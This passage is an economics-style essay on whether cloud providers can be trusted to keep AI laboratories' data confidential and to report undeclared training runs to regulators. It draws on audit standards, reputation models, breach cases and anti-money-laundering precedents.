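A SOC 2 report covers more of a company's daily operations. Accountants prepare these reports under standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its data processing. In a type 1 report, the accountants judge whether the company's controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a type 2 report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period,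 often six months to a year.

For example, a provider might have a rule that it cancels employees' access within a day of their leaving. The accountants could pick 25 people who left during the year and compare their departure dates with the access records. If the provider had missed the deadline for two of them, the report would list these as exceptions. Such tests are good at finding carelessness, but they would be much less likely to find a small group of managers who had agreed to copy a rival's weights and left no record, because the accountants test the controls that the company has described to them.

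The same kind of audit could help with the monitoring promise. Accountants could check that a provider had followed up a sample of alarms and kept the required records. But they wouldn't know how many training runs had never triggered an alarm.

### Who pays the auditor

In *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, AWS vice president Liguori acknowledges that AWS hired NCC Group to review the system's design. He quotes NCC Group's finding that the design had no gaps that would compromise AWS's claims. He refers readers to the report for its scope and methods, but his own summary does not mention that the reviewers did no testing. SOC 2 works in much the same way, since the company chooses and pays the accountants.

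Auditors have reputations to protect, and an auditor that approved a bad system might lose other clients. But it might also lose clients by being too strict. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested how much these incentives matter in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat.

The plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Under this system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. For about half of the plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant had met the limit, and the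 plants they audited reduced their pollution.

Pollution audits in Gujarat differ from security reviews of cloud systems, and nothing suggests that NCC Group misreported what it found. A provider is more likely to influence a review by choosing the questions. AWS asked NCC Group about the commands available to AWS staff but not about physical security, which matters a great deal to a laboratory that rents from a competitor. If laboratories or a regulator chose the auditor and set the scope, they could ask for hands-on tests and for a comparison of the running software with the design.

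### When future business is worth more than cheating

Damages and audits won't stop every breach, so it matters a lot whether a provider that cheats would lose customers. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the threat of losing customers is enough by itself to prevent cheating. In their model, no court enforces contracts and managers care only about money. If a firm cheats one customer, every customer knows by the next period, and none pays that firm a premium price again.

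Even when customers are this well informed, firms cheat if competition has driven prices down to costs, because they have no profit to lose. Klein and Leffler trace the idea of paying extra for honesty to Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than equally skilled workers because people trusted them with precious metals.

With an interest rate $r$, a firm that earns an honest profit of $Q_h$ every year will not cheat if a single year of cheating would bring in $Q_c$ and

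$$\frac{Q_c}{r+1} < \frac{Q_h}{r}$$

Cheating is profitable for a provider only if it is worth more today than the present value of honest profits that continue indefinitely. At a discount rate of 10%, cheating has to earn more than 11 times the honest annual profit.

A laboratory that negotiates a very low price may therefore weaken the provider's reason to be honest. Customers also need to know whether the provider is making a profit. *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality*, a reply to the model, objects that the model assumes buyers know sellers' production costs. In the reply's own model, buyers don't know these costs, so efficient firms spend conspicuously to show that they have profits to lose.

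Klein and Leffler assume that cheating always comes to light, which is unrealistic for data on a provider's own machines. Let $p$ be the probability that customers discover the breach, $G$ the provider's gain from it, $V$ the value today of the future profit it would lose, and $H$ any penalty it would have to pay. The promise holds if

$$G < p\,(V + H)$$

Suppose a provider makes $1 billion a year in profit from customers who would leave if they caught it reading their data. At a discount rate of 10%, those profits are worth $10 billion today. A rival's training methods would be worth $2 billion to the provider, which expects to pay no damages.

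| Chance of discovery | Expected loss | Does the promise hold? | Penalty needed to make it hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.5 billion | No | More than $30 billion |
| 10% | $1 billion | No | More than $10 billion |
| 20% | $2 billion | Break-even | Any |
| 30% | $3 billion | Yes | None |

Penalties are a poor substitute for detection. With a 10% chance of discovery, the provider would keep its promise only if it risked a penalty of more than $10 billion, far above the 12 months' fees that most customers could claim. With a 30% chance, it would keep its promise even without a penalty.

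Technical proof can raise the chance that a provider is caught reading a customer's memory, because doing so then takes more people, any of whom could talk. AWS has put all access to customers' data through one small part of the Nitro hypervisor, which Saidi argues is easier for people to audit because it is small. An auditor checking whether AWS has added a way to read customers' memory can therefore concentrate on that part.

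Even if customers can prove that a provider broke its commitment, this deters the provider only if it has enough to lose. If its future profits were worth only $1 billion, a gain of $2 billion from breaking the commitment would tempt it even if customers were certain to find out.

### Do customers leave?

The example assumes that customers who discover a breach take all their business elsewhere. Real customers have been more forgiving.

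In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting data from Microsoft, Google and other American companies. *How Much Will PRISM Cost the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry?* (Castro, 2013) predicted that American cloud providers would lose $22 billion to $35 billion in revenue over three years. The estimate relied partly on an industry survey in which 10% of respondents outside the United States said they had cancelled a project with an American provider. An analyst at the research firm Forrester thought the loss could reach $180 billion.

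Some customers did leave, including the German government, which ended a contract with the American telecoms company Verizon in 2014. But AWS's annual revenue rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016, according to Amazon's accounts. The increase shows that AWS kept most of its customers or replaced those it lost, though revenue might have grown faster without the disclosures.

The disclosures led Google and Microsoft to encrypt more of the traffic between their data centres, and led Microsoft to fight the warrant for emails in Dublin up to the Supreme Court. Concern for reputation may therefore have improved confidentiality even though few customers left. But customers could partly blame the government for the surveillance, and they would be less likely to excuse a provider that read their files to compete with them.

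In 2023, hackers linked to China, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, obtained a Microsoft signing key from 2016 and used it to forge logins to email accounts. They got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. The State Department, rather than Microsoft, discovered the intrusion that June because it was paying for more detailed logs than most customers had.

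An official review board concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture needed an overhaul. It also criticised Microsoft for taking months to correct an inaccurate explanation on its website of how the hackers might have obtained the key. Yet Microsoft's cloud revenue rose by 23% to $137.4 billion in the financial year that ended in June 2024, and by another 23% the year after. Demand for AI was growing rapidly, which could have hidden some lost business. Microsoft gave customers more logs for free and tied part of its executives' pay to security.

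Share prices show a similar pattern. If investors expected a breach to drive away many customers, the company's value would fall sharply when the news came out. *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (Acquisti, Friedman and Telang, 2006) found an average fall of about 0.6% around the announcement. *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) found a fall of roughly 1% when attackers took consumers' financial information and no significant fall when they didn't. These studies mostly cover companies hacked by outsiders, so they probably understate how investors would react to deliberate snooping.

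Amazon's online marketplace is a closer comparison, because Amazon sells its own products there alongside those of independent merchants. In 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported, from interviews with former employees, that Amazon staff had used data about individual merchants' sales to develop competing products. Amazon said its policies forbade this and that it would investigate. In 2022 it promised the European Commission not to use merchants' non-public data for its own retail business. Merchants had little choice but to stay, because so many of their customers shopped on Amazon.

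AWS is a separate business, and its terms already forbid this use of customers' data. But the marketplace case shows that outsiders can learn of such practices when enough former employees know about them, and that customers may stay anyway.

If only a share $s$ of the future profit leaves with the customers, the promise holds when

$$G < p\,(sV + H)$$

With the earlier figures and a share of 20%, the provider would lose $2 billion even if customers were certain to discover the breach. That only equals its gain, so no amount of technical proof would be enough without a penalty.

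AI laboratories might react to a breach much more strongly than ordinary customers, because a laboratory whose rival had copied its model would know exactly what it had lost, while a retailer that hears of a breach at its provider may never learn whether it lost anything. Anthropic and OpenAI are also large enough for their departure to hurt Amazon, and each already rents from several providers. The size of Anthropic's orders therefore helps deter Amazon from reading Anthropic's weights. For a start-up with one small cluster, the only protection of this kind is that larger customers might worry if they heard how Amazon had treated it.

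### Leaving is expensive

A customer can punish a provider only by moving its business. AWS doesn't allow cancellations or refunds for Capacity Blocks, which reserve AI chips for a set period. For some other long reservations, AWS keeps charging until the end of the term even if the customer ends the main agreement. A laboratory that caught AWS cheating might therefore have to sue before it could stop paying. Under Microsoft's 2019 terms, a customer that leaves a longer Azure subscription early also generally has to pay for the rest of it.

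A provider has less future business at risk if it expects a laboratory to keep paying under a long contract whatever happens. It would mainly lose the orders the laboratory had not yet placed.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes it easier to switch cloud providers. A provider can require at most two months' notice from a customer in the EU, and then normally has 30 days to help move the customer's data and applications. From January 2027, providers may no longer charge for the switch, including for transferring the data out. CoreWeave's *EU Data Act Addendum* accordingly lets customers leave on two months' written notice at any time during their order. AWS has similar addenda for the EU and Britain.

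The rules will help an ordinary business more than a frontier laboratory. They don't generally prevent a provider from charging a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, and they relax some duties for services built specially for one customer. A laboratory that spent two years adapting its software to one provider's chips would also still have to rewrite that software and find 25,000 spare chips elsewhere. In the middle of a training run, lack of capacity may be a bigger obstacle than any fee.

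### Secrets that stay secret, or come out late

All of this assumes that somebody eventually discovers the breach. A provider's researchers might learn from a rival's code that one training method had failed and drop their own plans to try it. The rival would see no sign of this in the provider's next model. Customers also can't estimate the chance of discovery from past cases, because they know only about the breaches that were discovered.

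Delay also weakens the deterrent. In the earlier example, a 30% chance of losing $10 billion was enough to deter a gain of $2 billion. If the breach took five years to come to light, the loss would be worth about $6.2 billion today. The expected loss would then be $1.86 billion, which is less than the gain, so it would no longer deter the provider from breaking its promise.

Managers may care even less about a distant loss than their company does, since a manager whose bonus depends on this year's model may have left by the time a breach is discovered. Criminal liability helps because managers remain liable after they change jobs, whereas the provider bears the lost revenue.

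For these reasons, reputation protects customers best against large, lasting practices that many employees know about, and worst against a single valuable theft by a few people (Raub's "golden opportunity"). The provider's technical safeguards therefore matter most for the model weights and the most valuable parts of the training code, even if customers are content to rely on reputation for the rest.

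### When a provider would rather not report

The same test applies to the monitoring promise, where cheating means failing to report a training run. The provider gains by keeping a customer that might have left over the report. It loses if the government finds out, fines it and stops trusting its reports.

Banks face a similar choice when they see signs of money laundering or fraud. JPMorgan held the main account of Bernard Madoff, who ran an enormous investment fraud. In October 2008, according to US prosecutors, the bank told the British authorities that his returns looked too good to be true but made no such report in the United States. He was arrested two months later. In 2014 JPMorgan agreed to pay $1.7 billion to settle the criminal case against it. The case shows that a firm can have suspicions and still not tell the authority that most needs to know. It doesn't prove that JPMorgan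 was protecting a valuable client, since prosecutors blamed failures in the bank's controls.

Higher fines can produce too many reports. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, models a bank that knows more about its customers than the government does. If the fine for missing a criminal is very high, the bank protects itself by reporting nearly everybody. The government then learns almost nothing, because it can't tell which reports the bank took seriously. Takáts points out that American banks sent many more reports after the authorities began to impose larger fines, while prosecutions for money laundering fell.

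The earlier example of 10,000 jobs shows how this could happen with AI training. The monitor raised 402 alarms, and about a quarter were correct. Among the jobs that raised no alarm, about one in 8,700 was an undeclared training run. Suppose that reporting a small customer costs the provider $100,000 in staff time and ill will, and that the government later discovers half of all the runs the provider fails to report. The provider reports a job if the expected fine for not reporting it exceeds the cost of reporting.

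| Fine for each missed run | Lowest chance of undeclared training that the provider would report | Jobs it reports |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 40% | None |
| $2 million | 10% | The 402 that raised an alarm |
| $2 billion | 0.01% | All 10,000 |

Only the middle fine produces useful reports. Suppose one of the alarms concerns the provider's largest customer, and reporting it would cost the provider $500 million in lost business. Even with a fine of $2 billion, the provider would report this customer only if it thought the chance of undeclared training was above 50%. Based on the alarm alone, the chance is about 25%, so the provider would not report it. The same fine would make the provider report every small customer but not the one most able to train a dangerous model.

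A large fine for missed runs also gives the provider a reason to break its confidentiality promise. If the provider ignored an alarm about a start-up, it would face an expected fine of $250 million. It could avoid this by looking inside the start-up's job, and under terms like those of AWS, it might owe the start-up at most $20 million if anyone found out. A government that wanted the provider to keep both promises would have to make reading customer content at least as costly for the provider as missing a run.

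Takáts suggests lower fines and a fee for each report, so that banks report only the cases they find most suspicious. A fee would discourage needless reports about small customers but would not make a provider report its largest customer.

A government could instead penalise a provider for skipping specified checks, whether or not it had missed a run. The American case against TD Bank was partly of this kind. In 2024 the bank pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $3 billion after prosecutors found that it had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for six years. Under such a rule, a provider that had done every required check would have no reason to protect itself by reporting harmless customers or opening their files. But it might do the checks without much interest in what they found, which is a common complaint about compliance departments.

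American law also protects banks from lawsuits by customers they report. A compute provider with the same protection would risk less by reporting, though a large customer could still take its business elsewhere.

That threat is weaker if every provider has to report all training runs above a stated size. A report would then not imply wrongdoing, and a laboratory couldn't escape reporting by moving to a competitor under the same law. The provider would also have little discretion to favour a large customer.
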